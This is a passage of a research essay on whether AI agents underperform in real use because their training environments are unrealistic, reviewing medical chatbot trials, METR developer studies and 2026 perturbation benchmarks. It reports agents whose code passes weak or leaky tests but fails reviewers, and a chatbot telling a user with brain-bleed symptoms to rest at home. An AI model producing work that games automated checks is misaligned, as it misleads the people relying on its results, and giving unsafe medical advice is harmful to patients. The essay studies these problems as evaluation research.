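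GPT-4 scored 92% on written cases, but clinicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and summarised them. The score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 could have replaced the physicians. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

### Members of the public asking chatbots for advice

People without medical training find it even harder to give the right information in a conversation and get the right answer from it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance,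 and list the medical conditions behind their choice.

Three groups used chatbots, one running GPT-4o, one Llama 3 and one Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The paper came out in February 2026, but all three models are now old.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose actions about as well as the control group but were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would.

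| Arm | Goh and colleagues: score | Bean and colleagues: named a relevant condition | Bean and colleagues: chose the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 74% | About 47% (calculated from the odds) | Similar to people with AI |
| AI alone | 92% | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with AI | 76% | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions and found at least one in about 69% of them, averaged over the three models. The models scored roughly 60 percentage points higher than their users. About 26 of those points were therefore lost before the model made its suggestions, and at least 34 were lost between those suggestions and the final answer.

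The first loss was partly due to missing information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the first message contained only part of what the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

The second loss had a different cause. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions barely better than chance.

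The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and the participants wrote short ones. Comparing the chosen course of action is fairer because everyone chose exactly one, and on that measure the models still did at least 12 points better alone than with users. The participants were also acting out their symptoms. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully than someone copying details from a page, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

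The chatbots were also partly responsible for the loss. A doctor who hears "my head really hurts" asks when it started and how suddenly, but the chatbots often didn't get such details. Their advice could also be inconsistent. Two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The models had enough medical knowledge to answer when given all the relevant details, but were less competent at getting those details from users. An AI-alone arm that starts with the full scenario does not test that ability.

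The model that does best alone may not do best in conversations with users. Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of the full scenarios, and Command R+ in 90.8%. In conversations with users, Llama 3 named one in 67.0% of cases and Command R+ in 73.2%. The margins of error for the conversations were about six points each, so the reversal could be due to chance, but Llama 3 no longer had a clear lead.

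Tests without human participants failed to predict these problems. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played the patients. The chatbots did better with these simulated users than with people, and the results varied less from user to user. Scores from the simulations were only weakly related to those from the human trial.

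### When combinations beat their parts

The pattern in medicine is common elsewhere. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to combine experiments that used different scales.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score 6.4 points higher than people alone and 2.3 points lower than the better of the two. The same data can therefore support both the claim that AI helps people and the claim that people make AI worse.

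People working with AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

This makes sense if people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. In terms of the formula's r and w, a bird expert overrules the AI mostly when it is wrong, while someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling it.

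Combinations of people and AI tended to lose when choosing between given options, and did better when creating something, such as a text or an image. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation, so the evidence for a gain there is weak. Most work by coding agents is closer to creation, because a person can keep the good part of a program and rewrite the rest, whereas a diagnosis is usually accepted or replaced as a whole.

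One reason for caution is that the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved language models and none involved modern agents. Another is that the method is slightly unfair to combinations. Even if people and AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any particular experiment, and the combination has to beat that higher score. This matters most in small studies.

### Comparing two models instead of AI with no AI

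In programming trials, the group working without AI is now the hardest to fill. METR's November 2026 pilot avoided this problem by giving every participant an AI, either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6.

Everyone also had the same task, speeding up a training script. Participants therefore could not hold tasks back, as many developers did in METR's follow-up trial, and had much less reason to refuse to take part.

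METR reports a 1.8-fold speed-up, which compares the time taken, not the results. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight.

An invented example shows why this is useful. Suppose a script takes 60 minutes to run. After eight hours of work, the group with the older model has cut that to 20 minutes. The group with the newer model reaches 20 minutes after 4.4 hours and 16 minutes after eight. The final scripts differ by only four minutes because each further improvement is harder to find, but the newer model saved nearly half the time needed to reach 20 minutes. The speed-up also depends on where you measure it. If both groups took an hour to make the easy improvements, there would be no speed-up at that point.

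The pilot compared two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps relative to no AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast at this task as they would be unaided, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 instead slows them to 0.84 times their unaided speed, as the tools in the 2025 trial did, Fable 5 makes them about 1.5 times as fast.

Researchers could repeat the comparison for each new model and multiply the resulting ratios to follow progress over several years, but the errors would accumulate. If each ratio could be wrong by a factor of 1.2, and the errors were independent, the product of four ratios could be wrong by a factor of about 1.4. Researchers would also still need one comparison with unaided people as a baseline.

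The 1.8 also doesn't show what the participants contributed. Fable 5 might have reached the same speed without them, or it might have wasted hours on a bad idea if a person hadn't stopped it. Running both models alone on the same script, with the same measure of speed, would distinguish these cases. If AI alone did as well as people with AI, the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 would be mostly in competence. If Fable 5 was no better than Opus 4.6 when working alone, but much better when working with a person, it would probably be easier to direct or correct.

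Measuring active time favours models that need little attention. That is reasonable if researchers' time is the scarce resource, but these models could use more computing power or take longer overall to reach the same result.

The task also favours AI. A program can measure running time precisely, and AI companies have good reason to train their models on problems of this kind. Deciding which experiment is worth running is harder to score and may have sped up much less. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts. A single task also can't show how much faster research as a whole has become.

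### Using old human times as the missing arm

Researchers could also use times from before people relied on AI as a baseline, so that nobody has to work without it now. METR already has such times for the tasks behind its time horizons. Researchers could ask programmers to do the same tasks with a current agent and compare the two sets of times. If a task took people eight hours without AI and takes two hours with it, the apparent speed-up is fourfold.

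It would also be fairly cheap. If 50 tasks took an hour each with AI, and programmers earned $150 an hour, testing one model would cost $7,500 in wages. Different people would have to test each model, because someone who has already solved a problem will solve it faster with any model.

But the old and new groups would not be randomly assigned. METR's original participants were often newcomers to the code and worked under a particular bonus system. If the new participants are more skilled, they will be faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

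The old recorded times are also imprecise. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this, the confidence intervals on agents' time horizons widened by only 14%, because errors on many tasks partly cancel out. Errors in the same direction on every task would not, so if the recorded times were all 2.3 times too long, the typical difference between two people, an AI that saved no time would appear to make people 2.3 times as fast.

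The biggest difficulty is that agents can now do most of these tasks alone. A person assigned to work with AI would only have to paste in the instructions and hand over the result, so the experiment would measure the agent's competence a second time and reveal little about working with it. Longer tasks would solve this, but there are no earlier records of how long they take people without AI, and new measurements would come from programmers who may be out of practice at working unaided.

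Benchmarks for AI research have a related gap. METR (2026) notes that most report no human result, or only the score that people reach after 8 or 40 hours. With an 8-hour score, researchers can measure how quickly people with AI reach the same level, as in the pilot. To tell whether AI helps more with the first hour's work or the last, they would need people's scores at many points.

### The case for testing people and AI together

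Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that AI researchers should make testing people working with AI a regular part of evaluation. They call such tests centaur evaluations.

Their main reason is that benchmarks influence what developers build. If every important test excludes people, developers have an incentive to build systems that replace people and little incentive to build ones that explain themselves well or ask useful questions. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' trial illustrate the problem. Exam questions contain all the necessary facts, so a developer training for a higher exam score has no reason to teach the model to ask when a headache began, even though doing so would raise its score in a test with real users.

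The main argument against adding an arm in which people work with AI is the expense. An automated benchmark can test a new model overnight, but this arm needs new participants every time, and people vary a great deal. Goh and colleagues planned their trial of 50 physicians to detect a difference of 8 percentage points. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of participants needed, so reliably detecting the 2-point difference they found would take about 16 times as many, or 800 physicians. The model would probably be out of date by the time researchers had recruited them.

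Simulated users would be much cheaper, but Bean and colleagues' results suggest that they shouldn't be relied on without being checked against real people. A compromise is to test every model alone and test people with AI less often, on tasks where people actually work with AI. For agents that run overnight unsupervised, the AI-alone score is the relevant one, because a combined score would include corrections that nobody would be there to make.

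## Can either kind of result reveal a realism gap in training?

Neither a productivity trial nor an autonomous test can reveal much about a realism gap on its own. A gap exists if an agent does worse in real use because its training environments differ from real use. Trials involve a person, autonomous tests usually take place in conditions simpler than real use, and neither compares agents trained differently. Adding an AI-alone arm to a trial separates the AI's ability from the person's contribution, but it still doesn't test the effect of training.

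A test and a trial can disagree for at least seven reasons, most of which have little to do with training. Yet people tend to combine the two kinds of result, and when an agent scores well on a test but doesn't save time in a trial, they conclude that its training taught it skills that don't work in practice.

| Source of disagreement | What differs | Could it be part of a realism gap? |
|---|---|---|
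| Task mix | The test and the trial contain different kinds of work | Only if training left out the trial's kind of work |
| Grader | Automated tests mark one, and people judge the other | Only if training rewarded the test's standard |
| Environment | The test uses a tidy copy, and the trial a live project | Yes, if training also used tidy copies |
| The person's unaided speed | It affects only the trial | No |
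| Delegation overhead | It affects only the trial | Only indirectly, if training made the agent's work hard to check |
| Elicitation | Testers and ordinary users prompt the agent differently | No |
| Model date | The test and the trial use models of different ages | No |

The choice of tasks alone can greatly change a result. METR found that agents' time horizons were fairly similar for mathematics and software, but far shorter for operating a computer by sight.

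An invented example shows how several of these differences can add up. Suppose an agent passes 60% of a test's tasks, and similar tasks take people 120 minutes by hand. With 24 minutes of overhead, the formula S = d/h − p predicts a 40% time saving. A trial instead finds a 20% slowdown, for these reasons:

| Change from the test's conditions | p | d | h | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 24 min | 120 min | −40% |
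| Reviewers replace automated tests | 0.35 | 24 min | 120 min | −15% |
| The project has unwritten rules | 0.30 | 24 min | 120 min | −10% |
| Participants are twice as fast by hand | 0.30 | 24 min | 60 min | +10% |
| Prompting and review take longer | 0.30 | 30 min | 60 min | +20% |

Half of the 60-point difference comes from the participants' speed and the overhead. The unwritten rules, which are the clearest difference in realism, account for only five points.

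The grader's 25 points are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues measure the gap with G, which compares the same agent's scores in simulation and in reality by the same standard. If automated tests mark the simulated work and reviewers judge the real work, some of the drop comes from changing the standard. But even when reviewers judge both, G can miss a flaw in the training. If they accept 35% of the agent's work in simulation and 35% in real use, G is zero, although the agent might have reached 60% in both if its training had rewarded acceptable work instead of passed tests. Researchers could find this out only by training the agent differently.

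### What tests have in common with training

We can learn about training from a difference in realism between a test and real work only if the training environments resemble the test. Some openly available training data does resemble it. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) describes three collections, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, which provide tens of thousands of runnable tasks based on real code changes. The paper also cites two analyses of SWE-bench in which a large share of the apparent successes involved leaked solutions or weak tests. Success rates fell by more than half once researchers removed these cases. If training tasks have tests that weak, training rewards some wrong fixes.

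*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* warns that synthetic environments typically offer limited scenarios, so agents trained in them can easily overfit to their particular patterns.

However, AI companies keep most of their training environments private. A company might have people or other AI models grade documentation and style during training. A coding test that ignores both would be less realistic than the training, and a difference between the test and real work would be weak evidence of how the agent was trained.

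### A slowdown doesn't prove a gap

The best argument for inferring a realism gap from the 2025 slowdown rests on a mismatch that METR investigated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, and many of the developers' tasks took about that long, yet using such models slowed the developers down. METR's August 2025 update suggested that part of the explanation was automated grading, which reinforcement learning also often relies on.

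METR ran the model alone on 18 of the trial's issues, and its pass rate was 38% (95% interval: 19% to 57%). The issues took an average of 1.3 hours by hand. At that length, the curve from earlier (with k = 1) predicts a 43% pass rate for an agent with a one-hour horizon. When automated tests marked both, the real issues were therefore not noticeably harder for the agent than METR's usual tasks.

The agent may even have done better than its time horizon predicted, because horizons are generally based on the times of people new to the work. If newcomers had needed five times as long as the maintainers, the predicted pass rate would have been 13%. This is some evidence against a large gap in the ability to write working code.

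However, none of the 15 submissions METR reviewed was ready to merge. Each had at least three of the five kinds of fault METR looked for, such as missing tests or documentation. A standard this strict can turn a time saving into a slowdown. If overhead takes 20% of the time needed to do the work by hand (an invented figure), a p of 0.38 gives an 18% saving and a p of zero gives a 20% slowdown. The real effect would be smaller, because people can repair and reuse rejected work.

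METR's explanation largely reconciles the slowdown with the test scores, since both could be right if the scores left out much of what the developers cared about. It doesn't explain why the agent neglected those things. Training on automated tests may be one reason, but METR had also used a basic scaffold with little tuning, and the two projects had unusually high standards. METR thought more computing power, better tools or examples from each project might improve the results.

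Becker and colleagues also had to reconcile their results with anecdotes from many programmers who said that AI was saving them a lot of time. They had found that developers could believe this while working more slowly, and they accepted that AI might really save time elsewhere, for example on small new projects. Both explanations concern the people and their work, so neither requires a fault in the agent's training.

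To test whether a slowdown reflects a realism gap, researchers would need to run the agent alone on the trial's tasks twice, once in a tidy copy of the project and once in the live one, and have the same reviewers judge both sets of work. If the agent did much worse in the live project, the developers' speed couldn't explain the difference.

### A speed-up doesn't disprove a gap

A large time saving for experienced people in their ordinary jobs shows that an agent is useful there. It also suggests that the agent's skills transfer from training, since you might expect those people to throw away most of what it produced if it had practised only in crude imitations of real work. But the agent could still be much less useful than its training scores implied.

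Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks in simulation but 50% in real use, and overhead takes 20% of the time a task takes by hand. People still save 30% of their time (S = −30%) despite the gap of 30 percentage points. Without the gap, they would have saved 60%. People can also learn which tasks the agent does badly and do those themselves, in which case the trial reveals little about the agent's weaknesses.

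Researchers could check for a realism gap by recording how often the agent's first attempt at the real tasks was acceptable, then running the agent on simulated copies of the same tasks. A rate of about 80% in both settings would be evidence against a gap. The saving alone can't show whether the rate was 80% in both settings or fell to 50% in one of them.

### A high score is only half of the comparison

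Some autonomous tests use real software and are hard to dismiss as artificial. In MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, which an agent that knew only a few tricks from its training could hardly do. This is strong evidence of competence under the test's conditions. But G is the difference between two scores, and a high score in a simplified environment is only one of them.

Agents that score similarly on clean tasks can differ greatly in how well they handle realistic problems. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) took 25 tasks from a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law and added one problem at a time, such as an error in the instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the clean tasks, 88 out of 100, but averaged 47 on the altered ones. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6. A 41-point fall is too large to ignore, though small differences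 between models mean little with so few tasks.

A high score would be evidence against a realism gap if the agent scored as well on a realistic version of the same tasks. That version should include the short requests, unreliable tools and interruptions of real users' work, and graders should judge the results by the standard those users need.

### Rejected work has several explanations

When maintainers reject code that passed its tests, the faults often look like those that training on tests would produce. The code works, but it is verbose or ignores the project's conventions, which tests rarely check. METR's 2026 maintainer review is therefore the most tempting evidence for a realism gap.

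The same faults can have other causes. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human fixes, and the agents had only one attempt and no feedback. METR concludes only that the result perhaps makes the 2025 slowdown "slightly less surprising".

Better elicitation might solve the problem without any change to the training. If adding "follow this project's style guide" to the prompt makes the code acceptable, the agent already had the necessary skill. Researchers should give the agent clear instructions and a round of comments before blaming its training. If reviewers still reject the work, researchers should next train two copies of the agent, one graded by automated tests and the other by reviewers' standards, and see whether reviewers find the second copy's work more acceptable.

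Language models might be able to apply such standards during training. METR suggested in 2025 that if this worked well at scale, the difference between passing tests and satisfying reviewers would be less likely to hold agents back.

### How METR tried to prevent misreadings

METR expected people to misread its 2025 trial, partly because they had misread its research on time horizons. Many thought the earlier paper's claims covered all tasks, but METR meant software tasks that a program can score. METR later wished it had made this clearer, especially in its blog post.

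For the new trial, METR considered emphasising the developers' mistaken estimates over the slowdown. But this relied on METR being right about which conclusion mattered. If METR was overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would itself mislead people. If METR published the data without a summary, other people would write their own, probably with less care and less knowledge of the study.

METR expected its main chart to circulate without the paper. It first considered giving the chart the paper's neutral title, but decided readers would then make up their own conclusion. Instead, it started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added details to the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size of the projects, and the number of people and tasks.

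These were sensible precautions against applying the 19% to all programmers. They do less to stop readers from concluding that training taught the agents the wrong skills, because the added details describe the people and their projects.

### How much should a result change your mind?

A result is strong evidence for a realism gap if it is much more likely when there is a gap than when there isn't. The rule for updating a belief is

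new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if there is a gap ÷ probability of the result if there is none)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of a gap, or odds of 1 to 1. You expect a trial with experienced developers to find a slowdown with probability 0.6 if there is a gap and 0.5 if there is none, since they might lose time on familiar code either way. A slowdown then multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, which raises your estimate from 50% to about 55%. A speed-up would multiply them by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which lowers it to about 44%.

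Suppose another experiment would give a positive result with probability 0.8 if there is a gap and 0.2 if there is none. If you start out 50% confident that there is a gap, a positive result multiplies the odds by four, which raises your confidence to 80%, and a negative result lowers it to 20%.

You would need about eight independent slowdowns to match that one positive result, because 1.2 to the eighth power is a little over four. Eight trials of veterans working on their own projects wouldn't be independent in this sense, because the veterans' speed could explain all eight slowdowns.

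Your final estimate also depends on your initial one. If you start at 20%, a slowdown would raise your estimate to only 23%, but the more informative experiment would raise it to 50%.

### An experiment that would isolate the gap

The more informative experiment would remove the person and change as little as possible at each step:

1. Choose one model, one set of tasks and one way of prompting it, and measure how well the agent does alone in an environment like those it trained in.
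2. Make one feature of the environment more realistic, such as the wording of requests or the reliability of the tools. Measure the agent again by the same standard, then repeat with other features.
3. Train one copy of the model in the realistic version, and give a second copy the same amount of extra training in the simplified version.
4. Test both copies in real use.

The benefit of realistic training is then

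R = (real-use score after realistic training) − (real-use score after equal training in the simplified environment)

The second copy is needed because any extra practice might improve the agent. If R is clearly positive, the lack of realism in training was holding the agent back.

A fall in the score at step 2 is not enough to show this, because realism can also make a task harder for everyone. A programmer who receives a vague request may also guess wrong. Giving people both versions of the tasks would show how much of the fall is particular to the agent.

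Researchers can already make a direct comparison in smaller control systems. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for internet-connected devices, compared an agent trained in simulation with one trained in the real system. The agent trained in simulation did much worse when tested in the real system. The study also had an intermediate stage that combined real inputs with the simulation. These agents were not language models, so the size of the difference can't be applied to coding agents, but the same design would be the right way to measure a realism gap in their training.

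### Studies that change the test environment

Several 2026 studies have done something like the second step with language-model agents. Together they cover the request, the tools, the screen and the grader.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with the task descriptions in two SWE-bench datasets. In 88% of the real requests, users stated only the problem, sometimes with minor details such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions of 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the real requests, without changing the tasks or their reference solutions, seven models' average success rate fell from about 47% to 40%.

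Kim and colleagues also tested which information mattered. For bug fixes, saying what the program should do instead raised success by about 8 percentage points, while steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference. For new features, explaining the reason for the request helped by up to 7 points. Casual wording had only small effects, which varied between models. Much of the fall in success therefore seems to come from missing information, which could hinder a human programmer too. The fall may also be larger than in a normal conversation, because they used only the first request in each session, and a real user could answer questions or correct the agent after its first attempt.

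Xu and colleagues allowed for this by letting agents ask a simulated user for missing information. They tested ten models with the same scaffold on two benchmarks, one of professional tasks and one that involves using software tools. They altered tasks by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error. Average scores fell by 21.8% of their original value on the first benchmark and by 26.4% on the second. On the second, leaving information out of the user's request lowered scores the most, even though the agent could have asked for it.

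To find out why, the researchers read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the clean task and failed on the altered one. In 27, the agent never expressed doubt about its values or conclusions. In 13, its first error was to accept a wrong value and use it in later work. You might expect this from an agent trained only on correct instructions, but Xu and colleagues didn't examine the model's training. They also read only failed runs, so they can't say how often agents notice such errors and recover.

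Browser agents make a related mistake when they take a misleading sign of success at face value. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered seven browser environments, including Amazon, Gmail and a patient portal, and classified six agents' failures. In six of the environments, this mistake was the most common failure and accounted for 58% to 73% of failed runs. In the seventh, the trading app Robinhood, it accounted for 29%.

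Realistic problems also lowered the scores of agents that operate phones. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-source agents with the same tasks and automatic checker as an existing benchmark, but added problems such as pop-ups, delays, larger text and a rotated screen. Overall success fell by 13 to 36 percentage points. Changes to the screen's appearance lowered success most consistently, because agents often tapped where a button would normally be, then tapped the same spot again. Delayed or lost taps had the least effect, because agents already tended to repeat an action that had no visible effect.

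These falls probably exceed what a phone's owner would experience, because the researchers added a problem to every task. If a problem occurred in one session out of five, a 25-point fall would lower the average success rate by only 5 points. The researchers also turned some failures into successes, on both clean and altered tasks, by adding a program that detects when the agent is stuck and prompts it to recover. This involved no retraining, so some of the failures were partly due to elicitation.

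Changing only the grader can also lower scores considerably. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the scores of the leading agents it lists fell by about 11 to 17 percentage points. The drop depended on the scaffold as well as the model. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 77.4% to 65.4% with one scaffold and from 74.2% to 56.8% with a simpler one. The model had the same training in both cases, so training alone can't explain why one drop was larger.

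### Studies that change the training

Robotics researchers often vary a simulation's friction, textures and sensor noise during training, so that the robot is less likely to face real conditions unlike any it trained on. Liu and colleagues recommend this technique, called domain randomization, for language-model agents.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AgentRobustBench*, after measuring how much such variations matter. They took 199 short tasks that require an agent to choose a tool and fill in its settings, then introduced 22 kinds of problem, each based on a documented fault or earlier research. Across 21 models, typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Temporary tool failures lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed lowered it by about 40. Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy.

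The researchers then trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 examples containing such problems. They compared it with a public version of the same model trained by the same method on clean examples. The two versions were about equally accurate on clean tasks. Misleading tool information lowered the public version's accuracy by 45 points and the new version's by 33. Tool failures lowered the public version's accuracy by 31.5 points and the new version's by 23.

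The second improvement is more surprising because the new training examples included no tool failures. The retrained model gave up less often after an error. Among its failed attempts, the share in which it didn't call a tool again dropped from 47% to 34%. It seems to have learned to persist, which also helped with problems it hadn't practised.

The two versions differed only in their training examples, so this is direct evidence that clean training caused part of the fall in performance. Changing the examples removed about 27% of the fall caused by tool failures, so at least that much was avoidable. The rest could reflect too little training, the limits of a small model or the difficulty of the altered tasks. The confidence intervals account only for the choice of test tasks, and a second training run might have given a different result.

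The final test was itself a simulation, in which the tool always failed on the first call and each task needed only a short exchange. Zhou and colleagues therefore showed that more varied training can help an agent handle simulated faults. They didn't measure whether it also helps the agent serve real users, and the strongest agents may respond to training differently from a model of this size.

But more realistic training isn't always better. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used a language model to imitate the environments in which other agents practise. Agents that learned to search in a controllable simulation did better than those trained with a live search engine. Even practice in invented worlds with consistent facts improved performance on real search tasks. The benefits shrank when the simulator lacked a detailed description of the starting situation.

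A simulation can therefore differ greatly from reality without creating a realism gap, if agents learn the right skills in it. A live search engine is more realistic, but researchers can't easily control what it returns or make an agent face a particular difficulty. This is a good reason to judge training environments by how agents perform after training in them rather than by how lifelike they look.

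Companies that train the strongest models could make that comparison in real use by training two copies of an agent for the same length of time, one in simplified environments and one in realistic ones. They would randomly assign each new user's request to one copy, and reviewers would judge the first attempt without knowing which copy produced it. The company would need about 1,060 requests per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 40% and 46%.
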